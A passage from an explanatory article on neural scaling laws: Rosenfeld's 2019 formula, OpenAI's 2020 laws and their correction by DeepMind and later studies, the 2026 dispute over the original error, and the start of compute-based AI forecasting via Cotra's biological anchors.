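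Rosenfeld and his colleagues thought Baidu's method required too much computation, because it searched for the best network again at every data size, including the largest. They instead chose a rule in advance that specified exactly how to enlarge a small network. In most experiments, the rule multiplied the width of the layers by a constant factor and left the learning rate and all other settings unchanged.

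### Five requirements and a formula

Rosenfeld and colleagues first plotted the errors of networks trained on many combinations of size and data. When they enlarged a network on a fixed data set, its error fell roughly as a power law and then leveled off at a height that depended on the amount of data. The same happened when they gave a fixed network more data. From these observations they drew five requirements for a joint formula:

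1. If either the network or the data set shrinks toward nothing, the error approaches that of random guessing.
2. With fixed data, the error falls as a power law in network size, toward a level set by the data.
3. With a fixed network, the error falls as a power law in data, toward a level set by the network.
4. Some irreducible error remains, however large both become.
5. The error changes smoothly and never rises as either one grows.

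The simplest way to meet the middle three is to add a power law for data, a power law for size and a constant:

S = 1/D^α + b/N^β + c.

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited network size, and c is the error that remains when both are unlimited. The constant b sets the weight of network size relative to data.

This sum grows without limit as D or N shrinks, whereas a real error stops at the level of random guessing, E0. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore added a correction. They wrote it with complex numbers, but it is equivalent to

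error = E0 × S / √(S² + η²).

If S is much larger than the constant η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to E0. If S is much smaller than η, the error is about S multiplied by E0/η, so the three parts add up. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this correction for convenience and did not claim the formula was the true law.

### A numerical example

For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the published constants are α = 0.75, β = 0.61, b = 0.76, c = 3.63 and η = 18.5. These constants give sensible errors only if D and N are fractions of the full data set and of the largest network, which had 25.5 million parameters. E0, the error from random guessing, is 99.9%.

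At full size both fractions are 1, so S = 1 + 0.76 + 3.63 = 5.39 and the error is about 28%. With an eighth of the images, the data part rises from 1 to 8^0.75, or 4.76. With a sixteenth of the parameters, the size part rises from 0.76 to 0.76 × 16^0.61, or 4.12.

| Images | Network | Data part | Size part | Constant | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full size | 1.00 | 0.76 | 3.63 | 28% |
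| All | 1/16 | 1.00 | 4.12 | 3.63 | 43% |
| 1/8 | Full size | 4.76 | 0.76 | 3.63 | 44% |
| 1/8 | 1/16 | 4.76 | 4.12 | 3.63 | 56% |
| 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 22.6 | 121 | 3.63 | 99% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 3.63 | 19% |

The formula can also show when a larger network stops being useful. On the full ImageNet data set, a network 28 times as large would shrink the size part to a tenth of the data part. The predicted error would fall from 28% to 25%, and further growth would hardly lower it without more images.

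### Fitting nine data sets

Rosenfeld and colleagues used six image datasets and three English text datasets. For each dataset, the largest network had at least 4,096 times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest training set was 64 times the size of the smallest for ImageNet and 32 times for the others.

| Data set | Content | Full size | Largest network (parameters) | Data exponent α | Size exponent β |
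|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects | 1.2 million images | 25.5 million | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR10 | Objects | 60,000 images | 45 million | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR100 | Objects | 60,000 images | 11 million | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DTD | Textures | 5,640 images | 11 million | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Aircraft | Aircraft types | 10,000 images | 11 million | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| UCF101 | Human actions | 13,000 images | 11 million | 0.93 | 0.54 |
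| Penn Treebank | News | 0.9 million words | 20 million | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | 2 million words | 20 million | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | 100 million words | 41 million | 0.74 | 0.56 |

For each data set, the researchers fitted the formula's five or six adjustable constants to results from 42–49 combinations of network and data. To check the fit, they divided the combinations into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. On every data set, the average relative error was below 1% and its standard deviation below 5%. The standard deviation is more informative, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average.

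The formula also fit networks scaled in depth instead of width, and three image network designs on CIFAR100, two of which the researchers trained with two optimizers each. They had to fit new constants each time, so these tests support the formula's shape but not a shared set of constants.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

The more demanding test used only small runs to predict large ones. For ImageNet, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images. That left 20 combinations of model and data size. The predictions for larger combinations were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, the average error was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

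These are relative errors, so a 4.5% miss on an ImageNet error of 28% is little more than one percentage point. The largest run in the ImageNet test used about 128 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, because it had 16 times the parameters and 8 times the images. That is a much larger extrapolation than the Bell Labs forecast of 1993, but unlike the Bell Labs researchers, Rosenfeld and colleagues had already measured the large networks when they chose their formula.

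Extrapolation worked poorly when the small runs were still close to random guessing, as they were on Aircraft, DTD and UCF101. A thirty-second of DTD is about 176 images across 47 categories, or fewer than four per category, and errors at that size are a poor guide to the slope at larger sizes. On UCF101, the error also rose slightly again for the largest networks, which the fifth requirement rules out.

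All the results assume constant training settings. Rosenfeld and colleagues hoped that a rule for adjusting the settings as size changes would produce the same kind of formula, but they left this to future work.

### Reading the constants

The data exponents, from 0.40 to 1.10, are much larger than Baidu's 0.07 to 0.35. The two sets of measurements are closer than they look, because Baidu didn't subtract a constant from the error. For a network of unlimited size, the ImageNet formula gives an error of 41% with an eighth of the images and 24% with all of them. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.26, fairly close to Baidu's 0.31 for image classification.

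The constant c is harder to interpret. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe this irreducible error as intrinsic to the data set, but their fits imply a lowest possible loss of about 3.9 nats per word for WikiText-2 and 3.2 for WikiText-103. The two data sets share the same test text, and WikiText-103 has the larger vocabulary, which should, if anything, make prediction harder. The fits used different types of network, so the constant probably depends on the network and the range of measurements as well as the text.

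### A rule for dividing compute

Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the formula to minimize compute. If every network makes the same number of passes over its data, the cheapest combination for a given error is the one where

α × (data part) = β × (size part).

For ImageNet at full size, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.46. A somewhat smaller network with more images would therefore reach the same error with less compute.

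The paper does not derive growth rates from this condition, but they follow from it. The best network size grows as C^(α/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(β/(α+β)). With the ImageNet constants, the best use of ten times as much compute is a network 3.6 times as large trained on 2.8 times as many images. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test the rule by training a network of the recommended size, but they published a method for finding a compute-optimal allocation before OpenAI's paper came out.

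### The three joint formulas

The formula from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind has the same additive shape. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, write the loss of a language model as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here α applies to model size and β to data, the reverse of the 2019 notation. Otherwise the formula is the sum S without the correction for random guessing. Minimizing it for a fixed budget gives the same balance between the two falling terms. DeepMind used this approach, along with two other methods, to correct OpenAI's rule for dividing compute. The additive form is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it with DeepMind's fitted constants.

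The missing correction matters more for text than for images. In the WikiText-103 fit, S never falls far below η. At full size, the complete 2019 formula gives a loss of 3.5 nats, while the additive approximation gives 4.2. The 2019 language fits therefore support DeepMind's exact formula less directly than the formulas' similar shape suggests.

Kaplan and colleagues combined the two quantities differently:

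L = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD,

where Nc and Dc are fitted constants and αN and αD are the exponents for model size and data. As in the other two formulas, the loss levels off if only one quantity grows. But without a constant for irreducible error, the loss falls to zero if both grow without limit. There is no correction for random guessing either.

The outer exponent also changes how data and model size interact. In an additive formula with a data exponent of 0.3, doubling the data always removes 19% of the loss due to limited data. In OpenAI's formula, once data is plentiful for a given model, doubling it removes about half of that loss.

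Kaplan and colleagues chose this form because they expected the penalty to shrink as 1/D on large data sets, though they acknowledged that this principle had less theoretical support than their others. In a footnote they mentioned a symmetric alternative, [(Nc/N)^αN + (Dc/D)^αD]^β, which is the 2019 sum without its constant when β equals 1.

Rosenfeld and colleagues justified their formula by the shape of their measurements, while Hoffmann and colleagues started from a standard division of error into three sources: the unpredictability of text, the limits of what a model with N parameters can represent, and training that ends after a finite amount of data.

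An experiment in Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), raises doubts about the second source of error. Rosenfeld had a "teacher" network label CIFAR10 images and trained "students" of seven sizes on those labels. The four largest students could represent the teacher exactly, yet the errors still followed the 2019 formula. Rosenfeld concluded that limited representation was not the main source of error. The result comes from one small image data set, so it may not apply to language models.

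### Who came first

Rosenfeld and colleagues published their paper four months before OpenAI's, so they were clearly the first of the two groups to publish a joint formula for data and model size. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020.

OpenAI's paper refers to this earlier work in two ways that seem to conflict. The main text describes "very recent work" that fits a formula similar to OpenAI's. A footnote mentions another paper that made similar predictions and appeared after OpenAI's work "was completed". The two citations have different labels but are the same paper, listed twice in the references with the same authors, title and preprint number.

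Taken literally, the footnote means that OpenAI had finished its work by September 2019. But the manuscript also cites a paper from October, so it was still changing after September. "Completed" can therefore refer only to the experiments and analysis, and no dated draft confirms that they were finished by then.

The difference between the formulas is some evidence of independent discovery. If Kaplan and colleagues had borrowed the 2019 formula, they would have had little reason to drop its constant, especially since they acknowledged that a language model's loss cannot reach zero. Together with the footnote, this makes independent discovery plausible but not proven. Neither team was independent of Baidu, since both cite its 2017 study as especially close to their own.

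In his thesis, Rosenfeld says that OpenAI followed with "very similar results" for language and confirmed them at a much larger scale, but he does not accuse OpenAI of copying. OpenAI's biggest model had about 37 times as many parameters as the biggest language model in the 2019 paper, and its training text had about 160 times as many words. Relations seem to have been friendly, since *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which Kaplan co-wrote, cites the 2019 paper and thanks Jonathan Rosenfeld for useful conversations.

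Hoffmann and colleagues do not cite the 2019 paper, although their formula resembles the one in that paper more than OpenAI's does. They credit Kaplan and colleagues with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. They derived their sum from a standard decomposition of error, so they could have reached it without knowing the 2019 formula, but it is unclear from their paper whether they did.

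## OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 and their correction

Four months after Rosenfeld and colleagues published their joint formula, Kaplan and colleagues published a much larger set of measurements on a single task, predicting the next token of English text. They fitted power laws for model size, data and compute, and derived a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Later work has mostly supported the power laws but not the rule, which put most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind replaced the rule in 2022, and researchers were still arguing in 2026 about why the original was wrong.

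### The experiments

The training text, WebText2, consisted of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, about 23 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and used subsets of the text as small as 22 million tokens to measure the effect of dataset size.

Most training runs lasted 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full text. Only the largest models showed any sign of overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training text), so the researchers treated the full collection as an unlimited supply of data. In nearly every run, the learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve, a schedule that became a central issue in the later dispute.

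Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the lists of numbers a model stores for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. When they included embeddings, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as the number of parameters, but models of different depths fell on a single line once embeddings were excluded.

Including embedding parameters hardly changes the parameter count of a large model, but it greatly increases that of a very small one. A transformer with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 (the number of values it uses to represent each token) has about 1.5 billion parameters excluding embeddings and 80 million in embeddings. A one-layer transformer with a width of 8 has 768 parameters excluding embeddings and about 400,000 in embeddings.

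### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one law for each quantity:

1. For models trained on ample data until they stopped improving, loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.
2. For a large model trained on limited data and stopped when its test loss no longer fell, loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095.
3. For the best model size at each compute budget, loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop-days.

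The first law gives a loss of 3.9 nats for a model with 1.5 million parameters and 2.3 nats for one with 1.5 billion. The evidence for the three laws is uneven because model size varied over about six orders of magnitude and compute over eight, but dataset size over little more than two.

The researchers also compared power laws with other curves, including logarithmic ones. Unlike in the earlier image studies, the range of sizes was wide enough for a power law to fit visibly better.

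The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. With the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of depths, widths and numbers of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another). A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Because the exponent is only 0.076, however, making up a 3% difference through size alone takes about 1.5 times as many parameters.

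Changing the type of network had a larger effect. Recurrent networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. The laws also carried over to other text. As the loss of models trained only on WebText2 fell on that dataset, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell by nearly the same amount.

Large models also learned more from each token. To reach the same loss, a very large model needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest one. This suggested that a team with more compute should train a larger model and stop training early.

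### Deriving the allocation rule

To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues used a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps. The derivation has five steps:

1. The loss is the sum of two terms, (Nc/N)^0.076 + (Sc/S)^0.76, where Nc and Sc are fitted constants. The size term is the loss the model would reach with unlimited training. The steps term is the extra loss from stopping after S steps.
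2. Training costs C = 6 × N × B × S, where B is the number of tokens per step.
3. With C and B fixed, replacing S with C/(6NB) leaves the loss as a function of N alone. The loss is lowest where 0.076 × (size term) = 0.76 × (steps term).
4. At that point the steps term is a tenth of the size term, so training should stop when the loss is 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.
5. Because this ratio stays the same at every budget, both terms shrink in proportion to the loss L. The model therefore has to grow as L^(−1/0.076), or L^−13.16, and the number of steps as L^(−1/0.76), or L^−1.32.

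The batch size, or number of tokens per step, also has to grow. Up to a critical batch size, a larger batch reduces the number of steps with little extra compute, and beyond it most of the added compute is wasted. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size grows as the loss L falls, in proportion to L^(−1/0.21), or about L^−4.76.

Multiplying the three growth rates shows that compute grows as L^−19.24. Loss therefore falls as C^−0.052, and the best model size grows as C^(13.16/19.24), or C^0.68. These figures use rounded constants. Kaplan and colleagues report a model-size exponent of 0.71 from their own calculation and 0.73 from picking the best model at each budget, and they adopted the latter. Since compute is proportional to N × D, data then grows as C^0.27.

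With ten times as much compute, a team following this rule would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Nearly all the extra data would go into larger batches, and the number of steps would rise by only about 7%.

Researchers at the time usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Compared with stopping 2% above the final loss, following the new rule took 2.7 times as many parameters and 7.7 times fewer steps, and reached the same loss with 65% less compute. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most about 20% more compute, so the exact size was not critical. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that big models "may be more important than big data."

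### A contradiction between the laws

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under the allocation rule, data D grows with compute C only as C^0.27. Under the data law, the lowest loss this much data allows falls as D^−0.095, or about C^−0.026. Under the compute law, the loss falls almost twice as fast, as C^−0.050, so beyond some budget the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allows.

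Their published constants show where this happens:

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss predicted by the compute law | Lowest loss the data allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its laws would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that each number could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It also conjectured that transformers might at that point have extracted everything predictable from text, in which case the loss there, about 1.7 nats per token, would be a rough estimate of the irreducible error.

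The paper describes the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. OpenAI's largest runs had used about 14 petaflop-days. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, used about 3,600, which was within a factor of three of the expected breakdown.

The contradiction depends on the data growing slowly. If data grows as C^0.5, as DeepMind later recommended, the lowest loss it allows falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law. A comment on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* also says that the newer laws apparently resolve the contradiction. The crossing therefore probably came from a wrong rule for allocating compute rather than from a limit of transformers.

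### How data should grow with model size

Kaplan and colleagues noted that Baidu had found data growing faster than model size, while they themselves found it growing more slowly. They did not explain the difference, much of which arises because the two groups were asking different questions.

| Source | Question | Growth of data with model size | Data for a model 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
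| Baidu, word models | Which model has the lowest error on a given amount of data? | N^1.45 | 28 times |
| OpenAI, overfitting rule | How much data does a given model need to avoid overfitting? | N^0.74 | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI, allocation rule | Which split gives the lowest loss for given compute? | N^0.37 | 2.3 times |
| DeepMind, allocation rule | Which split gives the lowest loss for given compute? | N | 10 times |

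Baidu's researchers had ignored the cost of training and used little regularization, so a network could be too large for its data.

OpenAI's researchers regularized every model and stopped training when the test loss no longer fell. They expected a larger model to do at least as well as a smaller one on any amount of data, so there would be no best model size for a given dataset like the one Baidu had measured. They instead estimated that a model with N parameters needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep overfitting from raising its loss by more than about 0.02 nats, roughly the random variation between training runs. For a model with a billion parameters, that is about 23 billion tokens.

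Baidu's exponent is therefore compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI's allocation rule does conflict with DeepMind's, because both are meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

### DeepMind's correction

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to remeasure the best split of compute between model size and training data, which they estimated in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for different numbers of tokens and found the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute. Second, they fixed several compute budgets and trained models of different sizes with each. Third, they fitted their additive formula to all the runs and calculated its minimum for a given amount of compute. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, much more slowly than OpenAI's C^0.73.

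Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the model size means doubling the data too, so training takes four times the compute.

The figures below compare the two rules at particular budgets. The OpenAI figures use the constants that Kaplan and colleagues published, and apply to training at the critical batch size.

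| Compute (petaflop-days) | OpenAI's rule | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 billion parameters, 17 billion tokens | 0.8 billion parameters, 17 billion tokens |
| 100 | 23 billion parameters, 58 billion tokens | 8.5 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens |
| 3,600 | 310 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | 51 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |

At one petaflop-day, a budget within the range of OpenAI's experiments, OpenAI's and DeepMind's rules agree. The error in OpenAI's rule was in the slope, so it became serious only when people extended the line to much larger budgets. GPT-3, whose budget is in the last row, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. For that budget, DeepMind's rule gives a far smaller model and OpenAI's gives a larger one.

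Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. This was strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its training data, although one comparison cannot show that 20 tokens per parameter is exactly the best ratio.

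### An error in one of DeepMind's fits

The third of DeepMind's methods contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's published plots and fitted the additive formula again. They found that DeepMind's constants fitted the data poorly and disagreed with the other two methods. DeepMind's confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

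The main cause was that the fitting software stopped too early. This software adjusts the constants step by step until the misfit barely changes. DeepMind's Chinchilla team had averaged the misfit over all runs instead of summing it, which made every change tiny. The team acknowledged the mistake, according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse*, a July 2026 essay on the history of these corrections.

The corrected fit strengthened DeepMind's conclusion. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. The best model size therefore grows with compute C as C^(0.37/(0.35 + 0.37)), or about C^0.51, in line with the first two methods.

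### Why the 2020 rule was too steep

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with OpenAI's results to the learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had set the schedule for nearly every run to the same number of tokens, and used losses partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, and a model usually improves markedly as the rate falls toward zero, so a run scheduled to end there would have reached a lower loss. The estimates therefore made short training look worse than it was, especially at small budgets.

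This became a common explanation. The blog post *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, for example, attributes DeepMind's different result to its accounting for the learning-rate schedule. But two studies in 2024 tested the discrepancy more closely and found other causes.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the gap between OpenAI's and DeepMind's exponents to OpenAI's leaving embeddings out of its parameter counts. This omits most of a small model's parameters but few of a large model's, so the count grows faster than the models' actual size. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study with OpenAI's way of counting and OpenAI's small models, they obtained an exponent close to OpenAI's.

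To estimate the size of this effect with OpenAI's vocabulary, suppose that 20 tokens per parameter is exactly right when the parameter count includes embeddings. A researcher doubles both the depth and the width of a model, which multiplies its non-embedding parameters by eight, and increases the data in proportion to the total parameter count.

| Layers and width, before and after | Growth in all parameters | Growth without embeddings | Apparent exponent for model size |
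|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 128 to 4 × 256 | 2.3 times | 8 times | 0.71 |
| 4 × 256 to 8 × 512 | 3.2 times | 8 times | 0.64 |
| 24 × 2,048 to 48 × 4,096 | 7.5 times | 8 times | 0.51 |

In the first row, the model without embeddings grows 8 times and the data grows 2.3 times, so compute without embeddings appears to grow 8 × 2.3, or about 19 times. That gives an exponent of 0.71, while the true exponent is 0.5 in every row. The bias nearly vanishes for large models, but OpenAI fitted its line mostly to small ones.

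Porian and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments and changed one factor at a time. As *Did Scaling Laws Collapse* summarizes their results, three factors accounted for the gap:

1. OpenAI left the output layer out of its compute estimate. This layer scores every token in the vocabulary, so it dominates the cost of a small model. In a model with 4 layers and a width of 256, it takes about four times as many operations as all the layers OpenAI counted.
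2. The warmup, during which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. OpenAI's 3,000 warmup steps used 1.6 billion tokens. A model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would pass 20 tokens per parameter before its learning rate had even reached its full value.
3. OpenAI did not tune the optimizer's settings separately for each model size.

The second and third factors made small models seem to need more training than they did, so at low compute budgets the best choice appeared to be an even smaller model trained for more steps. This distortion faded at higher budgets, so the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with budget than it actually did. Porian and colleagues found that their changes to the warmup and the optimizer settings lowered the loss considerably at small scales but only slightly at large ones, as expected if this explanation is right.

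After making these corrections, they reproduced DeepMind's result with a constant learning rate. Cosine decay lowered the loss but was not needed to find the right split. This is strong evidence that the schedule was not the main cause.

The two studies overlap because the embeddings and the output layer both depend on vocabulary size, so their effects should not be added together. Both studies attribute the problem to how OpenAI measured small models.

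*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested whether similar errors could affect DeepMind's result. It found that DeepMind's published descriptions allowed three different parameter counts for the same models, differing by up to about 15%, but that the choice hardly affected the fitted law or the best ratio. When the researchers deliberately distorted the counts, the main results withstood sizable errors. Systematic errors and errors that added a fixed number to every count did the most damage. A fixed addition changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a large model's, which is also why the missing embeddings did so much damage in 2020.

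### The dispute of 2026

In mid-2026, two blog posts brought the old discrepancy back to public attention. Weng published the first, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, on June 24. Weng had been OpenAI's vice president of safety research and later co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Weng works through both sets of laws and the attempts to reconcile them, and uses a toy simulation to show how easily fits can go wrong. Weng also discusses the explanation that OpenAI's and DeepMind's results differed because the two teams counted parameters differently.

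Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing large models at OpenAI, followed with *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. Almeida wrote that the original law was wrong because of a bug. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, sets out the argument in three parts:

1. OpenAI trained every model on about 130 billion tokens, which was plenty for the small models but too little for the large ones.
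2. The learning rate fell to zero at the end of this fixed run. Progress naturally slowed as it did so, and the flattening made it look as if the models had nothing more to learn from additional data.
3. The paper states that results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule". This was true for runs of a fixed length, but not for the unlimited data that the law was supposed to describe, and it discouraged readers from suspecting the schedule.

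The first two parts describe the experiments accurately. Kaplan and colleagues used the same number of steps for most models and let the learning rate fall to zero. The third part also has some support in their paper. They compared schedules on a model with only 3 million parameters and noted as a caveat that they had not tried higher learning rates for shorter runs.

The 2024 experiments are harder to reconcile with Almeida's conclusion. Porian and colleagues found that OpenAI's other choices accounted for the gap with DeepMind's result. If the decay were the main cause, correcting those choices should have made little difference, and a study that kept them but used a constant learning rate should have come close to DeepMind's result. The decay may still have affected OpenAI's own runs, but the experiments show that it is not needed to explain the error.

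Almeida's broader point about fixed training settings is better supported. The long warmup was part of the same fixed schedule, and it distorted the results for small models. "Bug" is misleading here, since OpenAI's code could have worked as intended even if the experimental design was biased. Almeida admitted missing the problem at the time and asked for a corrective note on the original paper.

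Sander Dieleman, a DeepMind researcher, shared Almeida's post and wrote that the error had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on models that were too large and undertrained. 新智元 ran a headline about a trillion's worth of wasted computing power. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse* criticizes the coverage as sensational and traces one of its claims, that French is 50 to 100 times more efficient than English for training, to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

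A rough estimate from the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues is that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40% less training compute. It would also have been less than a third of GPT-3's size, which would have made it much cheaper to run.

### The claims that survived

OpenAI's two basic findings from 2020 held up, and DeepMind's correction relies on both. Loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute over a very wide range, and researchers can use small runs to estimate the best way to divide a large compute budget. The correction mainly added a constant for irreducible error to the formula and changed the recommended split between model size and data by measuring it better.

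The finding that network shape has little effect also still holds, since none of these corrections depends on it. The advice to stop training before a model has finished improving still holds too. Under DeepMind's corrected formula, a model trained with the best split of compute between size and data still loses about as much from limited data as from limited size. Training it longer would help, but the compute would be better used to train a larger model on more data.

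Later work overturned the exponents of the allocation rule and the predicted breakdown at about 10,000 petaflop-days, which was derived from them. The individual exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 are best understood as describing OpenAI's models and text, because they depend on how the researchers counted parameters and trained their models.

DeepMind's ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on how a study is done. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reviewed why published scaling laws disagree, including on the best ratio. They found that studies differ in the equation they fit, how they fit it and how they train their models, and that any of these choices can change the conclusion.

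Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company also has to pay to run the model. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a model smaller than the training optimum could be worthwhile because it is cheaper to run.

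When data is scarce, the best ratio shifts toward larger models. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the laws guiding modern training assume plentiful text that a model reads only once. When new text runs out, a team can use additional compute only for larger models, more models or further passes over the same text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, found in experiments that the best model size kept growing with compute while the data stayed fixed. For 5 trillion tokens, DeepMind's ratio gives a model with 250 billion parameters. The law from Vegesna and colleagues, extrapolated to 10^29 operations, gives about 7,000 times as many parameters, spread over several models whose predictions are combined.

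## How scaling laws entered forecasts based on computing power

A compute-based forecast gives a date for some AI capability. The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a system with that capability, projects how much compute developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough. What developers can afford depends on their spending and on the price of hardware. Better algorithms bring the date forward because they reach the same result with less compute. Forecasters often multiply the three trends and call the product effective compute.

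A scaling law helps estimate the compute requirement. It can give the amount of data a model of a given size needs, or the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute. The projections of spending, hardware and algorithms extrapolate past trends and don't need a scaling law.

### Forecasts without a law of error

The oldest forecasts of this kind compared computers with the brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computer hardware to estimate when computers would match the brain's processing power. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list of failed forecasts, he wrote in 1988 that this growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Moravec's error was to ignore training. A computer as fast as a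 brain might be able to run a humanlike program, but someone first has to train the program, which can take far more compute than running it.

In "AI and Compute", a 2018 post on OpenAI's blog, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. The trend described an input to AI research, and the post gave no formula for what the extra compute would achieve. Some readers took it as a reason to expect a slowdown, since a single training run would have cost around a trillion dollars by 2025 if the trend had continued. Epoch AI later found that the post had overestimated the growth and that the trend may already have been ending when OpenAI published it.

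### Cotra's biological anchors

Measured scaling laws entered the best-known forecast based on computing power within months of OpenAI's paper. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

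Some of the same people were involved in both the report and the OpenAI paper. Kaplan and colleagues thank Cotra and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, among others, for discussions and feedback on drafts. Cotra writes that the forecast grew out of discussions with Christiano and Amodei, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, but that the conclusions are Cotra's own.

Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would need, so Cotra used six estimates drawn from biology, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Neither needs a scaling law. The other four start from the brain's computing speed and use a scaling law to estimate how much training data a model would need. Three of these assume a neural network of ordinary design and differ in how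 long each piece of training experience lasts. The fourth, the genome anchor, assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra gave 75% of the weight to the four anchors that use a scaling law and 15% to the two that do not. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low.

For the neural network anchors, the formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

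F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. H is the effective horizon, roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. It could be about a second for predicting text, or years for a task such as scientific research.

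The formula does not contain the loss. Cotra took from the scaling-law papers only the relation between data and model size.

### From the brain to a date

The steps below use central values from Rohin Shah's summary, a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra announced the report. The 1,000-second horizon is an illustrative choice.

1. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra assumes that a model built with 2020 algorithms would need ten times as many, or 10^16.
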